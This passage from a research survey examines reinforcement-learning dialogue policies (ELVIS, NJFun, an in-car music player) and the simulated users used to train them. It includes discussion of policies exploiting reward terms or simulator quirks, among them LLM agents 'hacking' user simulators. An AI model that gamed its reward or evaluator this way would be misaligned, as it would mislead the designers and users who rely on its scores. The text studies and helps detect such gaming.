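Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, considered caller effort, satisfaction and task completion as simple rewards and rejected all three. Effort, such as elapsed time or the number of turns, depends on the system and the task. Extra effort, such as having to confirm every utterance, lowers satisfaction without necessarily raising completion. Satisfaction alone doesn't measure whether the system helped the caller get anything done. Task completion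 alone would not have distinguished between ELVIS's options, because callers could finish their tasks with any of them. She therefore used PARADISE to combine several measures.

ELVIS had three choices to learn. The first was whether to use system initiative or a mixed form that let callers lead until they ran into trouble. The second was whether to summarise a folder by sender and subject together, summarise it by whichever of the two was more useful at that point, or ask the caller to choose. The third was how to respond when several messages matched a request. ELVIS could summarise them and read out the first, only summarise them, or summarise them and tell the caller which words would select each one. It kept the same options throughout each call to avoid confusing the caller.

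In training, ELVIS picked at random. Seventy-three people made three calls each, 219 in all, and carried out two tasks per call, such as finding out when and where Kim's meeting was. After each call they reported whether they had completed the task and filled in a satisfaction survey with a score from 8 to 40. The regression on these calls gave:

$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,N(\text{completion}) + 0.54\,N(\text{recognition}) - 0.09\,N(\text{barge-ins}) + 0.15\,N(\text{rejections})$$

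Callers reported completion themselves. Recognition is a score for how much of the callers' speech ELVIS understood. Barge-ins are the share of turns in which the caller interrupted, and rejections are the share in which ELVIS said it did not understand. The function explained 39% of the variance in satisfaction, and it did about as well on training calls that Walker held back from the fit. The regression kept neither elapsed time nor turn counts, and Walker doubted that these measures of length would carry over to other tasks.

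### A plus sign on rejections

The last coefficient is odd because, of two otherwise equal calls, it gives the higher score to the one in which ELVIS more often failed to understand the caller.

The likely cause is that two of the measures overlap, since the recognition score already takes rejections into account. If each rejection lowers the score, as a misunderstanding does, then of two calls with the same score, the one with more rejections has fewer misunderstandings. Callers probably mind "I didn't understand you" less than hearing the wrong message read out, so they would rate that call higher. If so, the plus sign correctly describes the ratings, but it becomes a problem once a policy can act on it.

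ELVIS had little control over rejections, because a fixed confidence threshold triggered them and the algorithm chose only the initiative, the summaries and the way of reading. Its choice of initiative still had an indirect effect, because callers who could say anything were rejected more often. Rejections occurred in 8% of system turns under mixed initiative and 4% under system initiative. The reward's fourth term, which rose with rejections, therefore gave mixed initiative a small bonus. The other terms outweighed it, since recognition was 0.72 under mixed initiative and 0.88 under system initiative.

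The sign would matter more if the policy could also set the confidence threshold. With 85% of training calls complete, completion has a standard deviation of about 0.36, so a completed task adds 0.27/0.36, or about 0.75, to the score. If the rejection rate had a standard deviation of 0.06, a policy that rejected 30 more of every hundred utterances would gain as much as it would from completing the task. It would lose some of this gain through the recognition score, depending on how that score treats rejections. A designer would do better to remove the term from the reward, even though it was significant in the regression.

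The sign on barge-ins is less strange, but it doesn't suit this system either. ELVIS lets callers interrupt to skip long messages, and Walker says that reading out the first match inconveniences them little only because they can interrupt. So the function penalises the interruptions that make this option acceptable.

### Six new callers

The learned policy used system initiative and always read out the first matching message. It summarised messages by sender and subject at the start of a call and by only one of these later on. Walker removed this switch before the test because it depended on how far callers had got with their experimental tasks, which a real service would not know. The tested version gave the shorter summary throughout. Training had not settled the choice of summary, and Walker accepts that the tested policy may not have been the best one. Six new people each made three calls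 to test it.

| Average per call | Training, system initiative | Training, mixed initiative | Training, all calls | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (8 to 40) | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Callers reporting completion | 87% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Rejections | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Barge-ins | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| System turns | 24.2 | 21.2 | 23.1 | 29.2 |
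| User turns | 21.5 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| Length in seconds | 339 | 296 | 312 | 369 |

Satisfaction rose by 4.2 points, a significant increase (p = 0.047). Completion also rose, from 85% to 94% (17 of 18 calls), but even if the true rate had stayed at 85%, 17 or more of 18 calls would succeed about one time in five.

The rise in satisfaction is harder to explain. Recognition has by far the largest weight in the reward function, and it did not improve. Barge-ins, which the function penalizes, doubled. Completion rose nine points, but that adds less than a tenth of a standard deviation to predicted satisfaction. On these averages, the learned policy earned about the same reward as the random mixture it replaced, yet callers liked it better. The policy may have been better in ways the function leaves out, or the six testers may have been generous. With only 18 ratings, the second explanation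 is hard to exclude.

The calls also became 57 seconds (18%) longer, and nothing in the reward discouraged this. Under the usual reward of 20 for success and −1 per system turn, mixed initiative would have scored −5.2 in training, system initiative −6.8 and the tested policy −10.4. The three were in the opposite order when ranked by caller satisfaction. The usual reward would match the callers' ranking only if a success were worth more than about 70 turns. This supports Walker's refusal to judge calls by their number of turns, at least for people who call to listen to their email.

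She notes that all the callers were novices, whose preferences might change with practice, and that every folder held only a few messages. Reading out the first match may be a poor choice for someone with hundreds of messages.

### NJFun's gain in completed calls

NJFun's builders trained it on task completion alone, the option Walker had rejected. Their measure was stricter than hers because it came from the system's log instead of the caller's opinion, and it counted a call with even one wrong or missing slot as a failure.

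Singh and colleagues recruited 54 AT&T employees for training and 21 others for the test, none of them connected with the project. They gave each person six tasks, such as finding a museum near Morristown for a rainy afternoon, to do in a fixed order. This produced the 311 training calls and 124 test calls.

The learned policy opens with "How may I help you?" and becomes more directive if it has to ask again. For the activity, it then reads out the list and accepts only an answer from it. For the town, it mostly asks a narrow question but still picks up any extra information. It confirms mainly when confidence is low, though the confidence level at which it stops confirming differs between slots and depends on whether the call has gone well so far. Singh and colleagues say they would not have predicted how it falls back when asking again. None of this looks unintended. The builders had offered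 the policy only actions that made sense to a caller, which ruled out most ways of going wrong.

The table gives averages per call. The first three measures come from the system's log and the other five from callers.

| Measure | Range | Training | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.274 | 0.059 |
| Completion with partial credit | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | 0.029 |
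| Correct slots in the query | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | 0.038 |
| Good, so-so or bad | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Easy to find the place | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | 0.98 |
| Knew what to say | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | 0.71 |
| NJFun understood me | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| Would use it regularly | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | 0.55 |

Exact completion rose from 52% to 64%. A comparison of per-caller averages gave a p-value of 0.059, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of roughly zero to 23 percentage points for the increase. The policy probably helped, but the trial does not show by how much.

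The two other log measures showed statistically significant improvement, but both are closely related to the reward. Partial credit gives points for correct slots as long as no slot is wrong, and the other measure counts a blank slot as half right. An exactly completed call gets the top score on both, as it does on the reward, so their improvement adds little independent support. Singh and colleagues also found that training on partial credit would have produced almost the same policy.

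The estimated MDP gave the learned policy an expected reward of 0.53, predicting that 77% of calls would succeed. Of the 12 training calls that happened to follow the policy, 10 succeeded. New callers succeeded only 64% of the time. Such a shortfall is common when an algorithm uses the same calls to choose the best of very many policies and to estimate its performance, because some of the chosen policy's apparent advantage is luck.

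The shortfall affects the comparison with hand-designed policies, because Singh and colleagues used the learned policy's score on the 12 training calls. That average, 0.67, was clearly better than the scores of four of the five hand-designed policies, which were between −0.6 and −0.08. The fifth, which always asked open questions and always confirmed, scored 0.27 on 11 calls, the same as the learned policy scored with new callers. Eleven calls are very weak evidence, but the trial gives no good reason to think that learning did better than this simple rule.

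### Callers who were no happier

None of the five opinion measures changed significantly, and three fell slightly. Singh and colleagues noticed that on all five, fewer callers gave the highest and lowest ratings than in training, but they have no firm explanation for this.

The design of the trial may explain why ratings were more extreme in training than in the test. The system made random choices in training, so one caller might get a lucky sequence and the next a run of pointless confirmations. The instructions also told callers that they would speak to a different version on each call, which may have encouraged them to compare. In the test, every caller got the same policy. A mixture of good and bad policies should produce more extreme ratings than a single decent one, even if the average is the same.

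Callers may have cared about getting the right answer even though average satisfaction stayed flat. In the ELVIS function, a rise of one standard deviation in completion goes with a rise of 0.27 standard deviations in satisfaction. NJFun's 12-point gain in completion is a little under a quarter of a standard deviation, so on ELVIS's weights it should have raised satisfaction by about 0.06 standard deviations. A trial would need around 4,000 calls in each group to detect such a change reliably. Weights from one service transfer poorly to another, but NJFun's weight on completion would have to be several times larger than ELVIS's for 124 test calls to show an effect.

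### Experienced callers and newcomers

Singh and colleagues then split the calls by the caller's experience. They counted each caller's first two tasks as novice calls and the other four as expert calls, because earlier work suggested that people catch up with experts after two tasks.

| | Training | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice calls (tasks 1 and 2) | 66% | 55% | below 0.3 |
| Expert calls (tasks 3 to 6) | 46% | 69% | below 0.001 |

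The gain for experts is large and unlikely to be chance. The loss for novices is not significant, but this is no evidence that the policy is safe for them, because the test included only about 40 novice calls. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of nearly 30 points to a rise of a few. A trial would need about 300 novice calls in each group to reliably detect a true fall from 66% to 55%.

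Experience may not be the cause. Everybody did the tasks in the same order, so the expert calls also involved different tasks from the earlier calls. In training, callers did worse on the later tasks than on the first two despite having more practice, so the later tasks were probably harder. The learned policy may suit harder tasks rather than experienced callers. Shuffling the task order could have separated the two explanations.

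Whether the policy is worth putting into service depends partly on the share of novice callers. In the trial, novices made a third of the calls. If the two percentage changes are right, the gain disappears once novices make more than about two thirds of the calls, and a public information line might well have more than that. The reward could still be good in this case, because the fault would be in the model of callers. Singh and colleagues note that a system with mostly novice callers might need retraining.

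### A music player for cars

Rieser and Lemon (2011), in *Learning and Evaluation of Dialogue Strategies for New Applications*, wanted to train a policy before any working system existed. They started from a Wizard-of-Oz study in which 21 people asked for music while steering a driving simulator. Six hidden operators answered in speech or by showing a list of songs on a screen. To imitate recognition errors, a program deleted words from two in five requests before the operators saw them.

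The operators were not a good model to copy. Asked for music by Björk, one of them displayed 43 songs to a person who was driving. Users complained that long lists distracted them, and most ratings fell as conversations got longer. The researchers fitted a reward to the average of two survey answers about how easy the task had been:

$$\text{Task ease} = -20.2 \times \text{turns} + 11.8 \times \text{completion} + 8.7 \times \text{presentation score}$$

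Rieser and Lemon object that earlier researchers had no empirical basis for giving 10 points for success and subtracting 1 per turn. Their own ratio is harsher on long dialogues. In their example dialogues, full completion is scored as 10 and earns 118 points, less than the penalty for six turns. An extra turn is therefore worthwhile only if it adds at least 17 percentage points to completion, compared with 10 under the ratio they criticise and 5 under the usual reward. The evidence for their ratio is weak, since their reward function explains only 14% of the variance.

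During training, the system computed completion itself and deducted points for every slot it had filled without confirming. The presentation score came from separate curves. For lists on the screen, the score peaked at about 15 songs and then fell more and more steeply. For lists read aloud, it was negative for four or more songs.

Trained on about 20,000 dialogues with a simulated user, the policy learned to keep asking questions until the number of matches was small enough, and then to present them at once. When one person asked for some blues, which matched 175 songs, it asked for the artist. The person named an album instead, and the system showed the ten remaining songs without first confirming the album. The person clicked on one and heard it.

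For comparison, Rieser and Lemon built a baseline that imitated the average operator. It read out up to three songs and put all longer lists on the screen. They could find no pattern in when the operators had chosen to present results, so the baseline did so at random, in 48% of cases. Seventeen new people then did 12 tasks each across the two systems, 204 dialogues in all, while counting objects in a driving simulation. They typed their requests so that recognition errors would not affect the ratings.

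| Average | Baseline | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Task ease (out of 7) | 4.78 | 5.51 |
| Timing of the results | 4.42 | 5.36 |
| Presentation on the screen | 4.57 | 5.32 |
| Presentation in speech | 4.94 | 5.55 |
| Would use it in future | 3.86 | 4.68 |
| Turns | 5.86 | 5.07 |
| Songs on the screen | 52.2 | 8.7 |
| Reward | −628 | 38 |

Every difference in the table is significant, and users also needed the help function less often. The article's conclusion gives the gain in task ease as 49%, but the averages differ by 15%. It also reports that the learned policy earned almost 18 times as much reward with real users, but that ratio is meaningless because one reward is negative and the other is positive.

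Most of the baseline's loss comes from the reward curve for lists. In one dialogue the baseline displayed 175 songs and ended with a reward of −6,577, of which the seven turns account for only 141. This exaggerates the user's dissatisfaction, which was hardly 40 times that of someone who had sat through seven unnecessary turns. Rieser and Lemon themselves observed that the operators treated everything above about 60 matches alike. The exaggeration did no harm in this trial because the sensible policy avoids long lists anyway. In a task where a long list is sometimes the right answer, it would make the system keep asking questions to avoid showing one.

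The baseline was also easy to beat. A simple rule that asks another question until 15 songs or fewer remain might have done as well as the learned policy. The trial shows that learning from a reward can work better than imitating people who do a job badly, but it doesn't compare the learned policy with a competently designed one.

### Does the fitted reward hold up?

Rieser and Lemon then refitted the reward function to the ratings from the user test. This is a good check because the policy learned from a reward function can make the ratings originally used to fit that function less applicable.

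| Ratings from | Completion | Presentation score | Each turn | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden operators | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.20 | 12% |
| Baseline | – | 0.54 | −0.34 | 55% |
| Learned policy | – | 0.49 | −0.36 | 48% |

The functions for the baseline and the learned policy are nearly identical, and the signs stayed the same. Training on the reward did not visibly change what users liked. This is a better result than in the weather-information trials, where a new dialogue manager led to an entirely new set of terms. However, the same 17 people rated both systems, so part of the agreement only reflects the consistency of each person's preferences.

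The function that the policy trained on fits the later two much less well. One point of presentation score was worth a little under half a turn with the hidden operators and about one and a half turns with the working systems. Completion dropped out because users completed almost every task. A policy trained on either of the later functions would have no reason to confirm anything, since confirmation takes a turn and its only benefit is a correct result.

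Rieser and Lemon call the reward relatively stable and report that its predictions were off by 15% to 18% of the largest possible error. Those figures are less impressive when compared with guessing the average rating every time. For the learned policy, whose ratings had a standard deviation of 1.44, that guess would be off by about 1.44, while the fitted function was off by 1.06. For the hidden-operator data, the function was only slightly better than guessing the average. They conclude that such a reward is a valid first estimate and that ratings of a working system are more reliable. That seems right, so a designer should plan to refit the reward at least once.

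### What moved with the reward

| | ELVIS (2000) | NJFun (2002) | Music player (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Fitted function of four measures | Exact completion | Fitted function of three measures |
| People in the test | 6 | 21 | 17 |
| Compared with | Random choices | Random choices | Imitation of human operators |
| Measures in the reward | Completion up, recognition flat, barge-ins doubled | Completion up | Fewer turns, shorter lists |
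| Other measures | Satisfaction up, longer calls | Partial completion up, opinions flat | Ratings up, driving unchanged |

Satisfaction rose in the two trials whose reward was fitted to satisfaction ratings, ELVIS and the music player, and stayed flat in NJFun, which rewarded only completion. The trials differ too much to show that fitted rewards please callers and simple ones don't. ELVIS's callers became more satisfied although the measures in its fitted reward hardly improved, the music player was compared with a poor baseline, and NJFun's test was too small to detect the gain in satisfaction that its extra completed calls would probably bring.

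The evidence about length is more consistent. ELVIS's reward gave no credit for short calls, and its calls became longer. The music player's reward heavily penalized every turn, and its dialogues became shorter. Like ELVIS, NJFun had no turn penalty, but Singh and colleagues do not report whether its calls got longer. Training gives a policy no incentive to limit anything the reward does not penalize, so a designer who cares about length has to penalize it or at least measure it.

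A measure does not always improve when it is included in the reward. ELVIS's reward function penalised barge-ins, yet callers interrupted the tested policy twice as often. The barge-in weight of 0.09 was the smallest of the four, and a policy can do worse on a term with a small weight and still have a higher expected reward if it gains enough on other terms. Reading messages out at once may have raised ELVIS's expected reward in this way.

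Driving performance is the most important outcome left out of the reward in any of these trials, because using a car's music player can cause an accident. The operators' long lists had distracted people, and the learned policy cut the average list from 52 songs to 9, but Rieser and Lemon found no significant difference in how well people did the driving task. That task, counting objects in a simulation, may be too easy to show the effect of glancing at a screen, and a trial with 17 people can miss real differences. The reward included users' opinion of whether switching between speech and screen had distracted them, but not their driving performance. A car maker would need to measure that separately before relying on the higher ratings.

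## Policies fitted to a simulated caller

ELVIS and NJFun learned from a few hundred real calls each. The music player's policy needed far more dialogues than its builders could have collected from drivers, so Rieser and Lemon trained it on a simulated user. Most researchers who trained dialogue policies also used simulated users.

### Why researchers stopped training on real calls

Pietquin gives two practical reasons for training on simulated callers. A learning system has to try actions whose results it can't predict, and real callers would react badly to the incoherent ones. It also needs tens of thousands of dialogues. In their 2006 survey, Schatzmann and colleagues add that recorded calls cover only the choices that the recorded systems made. If no system ever asked for the date and time together, the recordings don't show how callers respond to that question. One group in the survey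 worked with about 10<sup>87</sup> possible dialogue states, while the annotated collections of the time held around a thousand dialogues.

To build a simulated user, researchers estimate from recorded calls how people respond to each system action. Designers can then train the dialogue manager on the simulated user for as long as they like, and the manager can try questions that no earlier system asked. Almost all simulated users work with intentions, such as "destination: London", instead of words, because the manager's next move shouldn't depend on the phrasing.

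### From response tables to agendas

The simplest simulated user is a table of response probabilities. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed it in 1997 as the bigram model, so called because it uses only pairs, the system's last action a<sub>s</sub> and the user's reply a<sub>u</sub>:

$$P(a_u \mid a_s)$$

Researchers estimate the probability of each simulated reply by counting. If callers named a town in 150 of the 200 recorded turns after a system asked for one, the simulated caller names a town with probability 0.75. Each reply is generated independently of the earlier ones, so the simulated caller can give New York as the departure city and, a turn later, as the destination.

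Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert trained their flight-information system on a stricter version of the simulated caller. It has one probability that the caller supplies the requested item and another for how many extra items the caller volunteers, and it rules out replies that don't fit the question. They estimated a few of these probabilities from recordings and set the rest by common sense. This caller can still change its destination from turn to turn for no reason.

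A fixed goal solves that problem. Scheffler and Young wrote down what the caller wanted before each simulated call and mapped every path a call could take as a network. At some junctions the goal determines the caller's next move, and at others the program picks at random with probabilities taken from data. The drawback is that somebody has to draw much of the network by hand for each new task. Pietquin kept the goal but dropped the network. He made Levin's probabilities depend on the goal and on what the caller has already said:

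$$P(\text{provide } A \mid \text{request } A, \text{goal}, \text{memory})$$

A counter records how often the simulated caller has repeated each item, and the chance that the caller hangs up can rise with this count. All the probabilities were chosen by hand.

Agenda-based simulated users, which Schatzmann and others introduced in 2007, store what the caller still has to say as a stack. A caller who wants a cheap Italian restaurant and its telephone number starts with those items on the stack. A question from the system adds an answer to the top, a misunderstanding adds a correction, and the caller takes one or more items off each turn. This keeps the caller consistent without a map of every possible call. Pietquin notes that researchers can estimate the model's parameters from data.

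### How closely simulated callers matched real ones

Schatzmann, Georgila and Young (2005), in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained the bigram, Levin and Pietquin simulated users on nine tenths of 697 calls to the Communicator travel systems. They then gave each one the system turns from the remaining calls and compared its replies with the callers' own.

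| Simulated user | Share of its actions that matched the real caller's | Share of the real caller's actions that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 18% | 22% |
| Levin | 38% | 32% |
| Pietquin | 40% | 33% |

This is a strict measure, since a caller could sensibly have said something else. The researchers therefore also generated 150 complete dialogues with each simulated user, and these differed from real calls in ways that matter more for training. The Levin and Pietquin users completed their flight bookings more often than real callers but took longer, probably because real callers hang up when a call drags on. The simulated users also rarely said anything the system could not interpret, while real callers made such requests, asking for window seats and rental-car insurance. Nor did the simulated users' goals change during a call, whereas a real traveller may want a window seat until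 they hear that an aisle seat is much cheaper.

A policy can exploit each of these differences. Suppose 5% of real callers hang up at every extra turn. Near the end of a call that would otherwise succeed, an extra turn then loses 1 under the usual reward, plus an average of 1 more from the 5% chance of losing the success reward of 20. If simulated callers never hang up, the penalty in simulation is only half the real one, and the policy will ask questions that aren't worth asking. If simulated callers never change their minds, asking whether they have earns nothing, and the algorithm will learn to leave the question out.

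### Testing each policy on another simulator

Researchers usually tested a learned policy on the simulated user it was trained on, which Paek calls "essentially cheating". Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005), in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, measured how misleading such tests were. They built the same three simulated users from the Communicator calls, trained one policy on each, and tested every policy on all three.

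The task was to book a one-way flight with four slots: origin, destination, date and time. Each slot could be unknown, known or confirmed, which makes 81 states. In one turn the system could request, implicitly confirm, explicitly confirm or ignore each slot, or hang up, which gave 256 possible actions. Fixed rules blocked senseless actions, such as confirming a slot that had no value. The reward was 20 for filling and confirming all four slots and −1 for every system action, with a discount factor of 0.9. Each policy trained on 100,000 dialogues. Training on a million dialogues produced the same policies, so too little training doesn't explain the results.

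The researchers scored the tests with a measure that also rewards partial success, giving 25 points for each filled slot and 25 more for each confirmed one, minus one point per system action. Every policy, when tested on the simulator that had trained it, beat all four hand-built Communicator systems. Even the bigram policy scored 129.9, compared with 108.2 for the best hand-built system. The comparison is unfair to the hand-built systems, however, because they earned their scores with real callers.

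The bigram policy scored 62.9 on the Pietquin user, less than half its score on the bigram user and far below the best hand-built system. On the bigram user, however, the Levin and Pietquin policies did about as well as the policy trained on it. The 2006 survey reports the same pattern on a larger dataset.

The researchers conclude that a policy learned from a good simulator generalises well, and that developing realistic simulated users should be a high priority. The evidence that such policies generalise is fairly thin. The experiment had only one poor simulator, and the two better ones are closely related, since Pietquin's extends Levin's. All three came from the same recordings, and no real callers used the learned policies.

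The Levin and Pietquin policies also scored higher on their own simulators than the bigram policy did on the bigram simulator. The researchers take this as a sign that a more sophisticated simulator leads to a better policy. But all three policies did equally well on the bigram user, so some of the difference may be because the Levin and Pietquin users are easier to deal with.

### What the policies had learned

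All three policies began by asking for all four slots at once. On average they requested more than 90% of the missing slots in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the hand-built systems. The 2006 survey illustrates this with a system that asks for the origin, destination, date, time, airline and choice of seat in a single turn, and a simulated caller who answers all six questions in order.

Suppose a simulated caller supplies each requested slot with probability 0.8, however many the system requests. Asking for four slots one at a time takes 5 turns on average, while asking each time for everything still missing takes about 1.8, so asking for everything is the best policy for such callers. If a caller could answer only one question per turn, with the same reliability, both methods would take 5 turns. Real callers are probably somewhere in between, and long answers are also harder to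 recognise. None of the three simulators allowed for this, and the researchers suspect that the high scores came partly from the fact that the simulated callers were unrealistically cooperative.

Another quirk of the bigram policy was that in many states it only repeated what it had heard, as in "You're flying to Boston", without asking anything. In the recordings, systems often combined such implicit confirmations with a question, and callers answered the question. The bigram user treats every system action separately, so it responds to the confirmation even when there is no question. The Levin and Pietquin users are much less likely to respond, especially if the value is correct. With the Pietquin user, the bigram policy could spend several turns repeating itself to a silent caller and be penalized for each one.

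Schatzmann and colleagues also checked the policies against real calls. For each of 643 recorded calls, they measured how closely the system's actions matched the learned policy and whether closer matches went with higher scores. The correlations were 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for the bigram. This order is consistent with the other tests, but even the highest correlation explains only 8% of the variation in scores. The researchers call the bigram's correlation statistically insignificant because it is below 0.195, but that threshold fits a sample of about 100 calls. With 643 calls, a correlation of 0.16 is significant. The check also provides little evidence about asking for four slots at once, because none of the recorded systems behaved like the learned policies.

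### Is the reward or the caller at fault?

A policy's score in simulation depends on both the reward and the simulated caller, so a fault in either can produce the same result. The policy that asked four questions at once and Pietquin's policy of reading out 97 notebooks both scored well. In both cases the algorithm had found a very good policy for the problem it was given, so more training would not have helped.

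The reward in the flight-booking experiment was −1 per system action, however many questions the action contained. With real callers, the same reward would have discouraged overloaded questions, because they lead to recognition errors, extra turns and abandoned calls. The simulated caller therefore needs fixing, rather than the reward. A designer could add a penalty for each question instead, but this might also suppress useful questions such as "Where are you flying from and to?", and the policy could still exploit the simulated caller's compliance in other ways.

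The notebook policy resulted from how success was measured, and a more realistic simulated caller would not have prevented it. The system read out its results as it ended the call, so the caller could do nothing afterward to lower the score.

Testing a policy on a second simulator can help show whether it is fitted to the first. The notebook policy would probably score well with any caller who starts by naming a type of computer, whereas the bigram policy's score fell by half with a different simulated caller. But this test cannot expose a fault that all the simulators share. All three simulated users answered four questions as readily as one, so the overloaded question did well on the better simulators too. The researchers found this problem by looking at what the policies did.

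### Language models as simulated users

More recent simulated users are often large language models that researchers instruct to play a person with a particular goal. They usually test text-based assistants and customer-service agents, not telephone dialogue managers. These simulated users write full sentences and need no recorded calls, but the underlying model has usually been trained to be a helpful assistant. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) argues that such models simulate cooperative, well-organised users and can therefore make assistants look better than they are.

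Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, show how large the effect can be on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer-service requests using tools such as a booking database. They kept the agent the same and changed only who played the customer:

| Customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| Real people | 63.6% |
| Three leading commercial models | 82.4% to 84.4% |
| Two small pretrained models | 47.6% and 48.7% |

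Purpose-built simulators, including the researchers' own, came within 10.3 points of the rate with real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language-model simulators with 451 people on the same test and also found that simulators made the tasks easier. The simulators always gave positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to.

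The error can go in either direction, so designers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's retail tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users overestimated the agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. Results varied by up to nine points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

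More capable models don't necessarily simulate users more realistically. *OdysSim* (2026) ranks Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4 among the weakest at imitating how people volunteer information, ask for clarification and react to the agent. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), giving a model a description of a particular user brought its ratings of assistants closer to human ratings, but longer descriptions made it worse at imitating that user's style of interaction.

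An inflated success rate does not necessarily mislead training. If every agent scored 20 points higher with simulated users, the best agent would still be the best. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a study that found similar slopes for people and for simulated copies of them, which suggests that simulators can sometimes get the effect of a change right. The danger for training is a simulator that rewards behaviour that wouldn't work on people. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) describes one example, a simulated user that agrees with the agent's mistakes.

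*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment on this problem, which it calls "user-simulator hacking". One agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied very little, and another with a more varied one. The first agent earned higher rewards and reached them sooner, and it kept scoring well on its own simulator throughout training. On a different simulator, its score rose at first and then fell as training continued. The bigram policy failed in a similar way, but here more training made the failure worse.

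The best evidence from real users comes from Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a small assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. The reward was always the average score from two language-model judges, so it can't explain any difference between the assistants. One simulated user was a model instructed to play a person, and another was the same model after further training on what people wrote in real chatbot conversations.

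The assistant trained with the role-playing model earned higher rewards in training, but in a study with 283 people it won only 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the other, more realistic simulator won 58.1%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. The researchers also tested each assistant on the other's simulator. As in 2005, the assistant trained with the role-playing model did much worse with the more realistic simulator, but the other assistant did not do much worse with the role-playing model.

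Using a larger model to play the user helped when the model had trained on real users' messages, but not when it was only role-playing. On a benchmark of real conversations, increasing the trained simulator's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate over the untrained one from 67.9% to 75.0%. The benchmark somewhat favours this simulator, because both draw on the same collection of chatbot conversations. The gains were largest in open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding, where a correct answer matters more than how the assistant deals with the user.

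Phan and colleagues trained their simulated user to be difficult as well as realistic. It learned 13 behaviours from real conversations, including gradually changing its requirements and refusing to clarify a request. On all nine other simulators used for testing, agents trained with it did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. This cross-test is much broader than the one in 2005, but it would still not reveal a weakness that all nine simulators share.

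## How designers detected and corrected unwanted policies

An unintended policy scores well on the reward as written, so designers cannot detect it from the training score. Pietquin found the policy that listed 97 notebooks because he had also calculated the average match. Schatzmann and colleagues found the overloaded question by looking at which actions their policies chose. Designers had about six such checks, which differ in the faults they can find and the number of calls they need.

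### Reading the policy as a table

NJFun's state was small enough for Singh and colleagues to print the whole policy on one page. Their table has a row for each of the 42 states in which the system had a choice. Each row gives the state as seven digits, then the two candidate actions, with the learned one in bold. In the row 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, for example, NJFun has greeted the caller and heard an activity with low confidence, and it can either confirm the activity or move on.

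Anyone who knows how the dialogue states are coded can read down the rows of NJFun's policy table and look for choices that make no sense. In some rows neither action is in bold, because both had exactly the same value. NJFun still chose at random in those states during its final test, which an average score would not have shown.

Reading the table row by row misses problems that develop over several turns. In the Stanhope call, the builders had approved every action for its state, but the caller still named the town when the recogniser accepted only times of day. The table also doesn't show how often each state occurs, so a bad choice in a common state looks no worse than one in a rare state.

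The policies of larger systems are harder to inspect. Williams (2008), in *Integrating expert knowledge into POMDP optimization for spoken dialog systems*, describes a voice dialler that connects callers to AT&T employees by name. Its policy depended on two probabilities and three facts, such as whether several employees shared the name. The three facts have twelve combinations, so a designer could draw the policy as twelve small maps with the two probabilities as axes. The best deep Q-network in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* has hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and takes in probabilities for every slot, so nobody can read its policy as a table. Designers of such systems have to count the policy's actions or watch individual calls. Williams set up a web page that shows the dialler's beliefs and its choice of action during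 a call.

### Measuring what the reward leaves out

Singh and colleagues reported seven measures besides the reward for NJFun, which is how they knew that callers were no happier although more calls succeeded. Designers can decide what to measure by asking what a policy could make worse in order to raise its reward. Under the usual reward, a policy could pack more questions or longer lists into each turn, so it helps to record call length in seconds as well as turns. It could also guess instead of checking, and because the reward is the same for a wrong answer as for no answer, designers need to count the two separately. Paek notes that misunderstanding a caller can do more harm than rejecting something the system heard correctly.

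Checking a new policy for changes in measures other than the reward can reveal only problems that those measures capture, and it also raises false alarms. A designer who tests seven independent measures at the 5% level has about a 30% chance of finding at least one statistically significant change when nothing has changed. Measures that rise and fall with the reward, as NJFun's partial credit did, cause fewer false alarms but add little information.

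### Splitting the results by caller

An average can rise while one group of callers does worse. Singh and colleagues found that the learned policy's effect differed between their six tasks (p < 0.01). This led them to separate novice from expert calls, which showed that the gain came entirely from practised callers.

They had also balanced the training and test groups by gender, first language and experience with dialogue systems, and performance did not depend significantly on any of the three. But the test had only 21 people, so a comparison between halves of the group, with about ten people in each, could miss a real difference. A trait can also determine who gains from a new policy without changing average performance.

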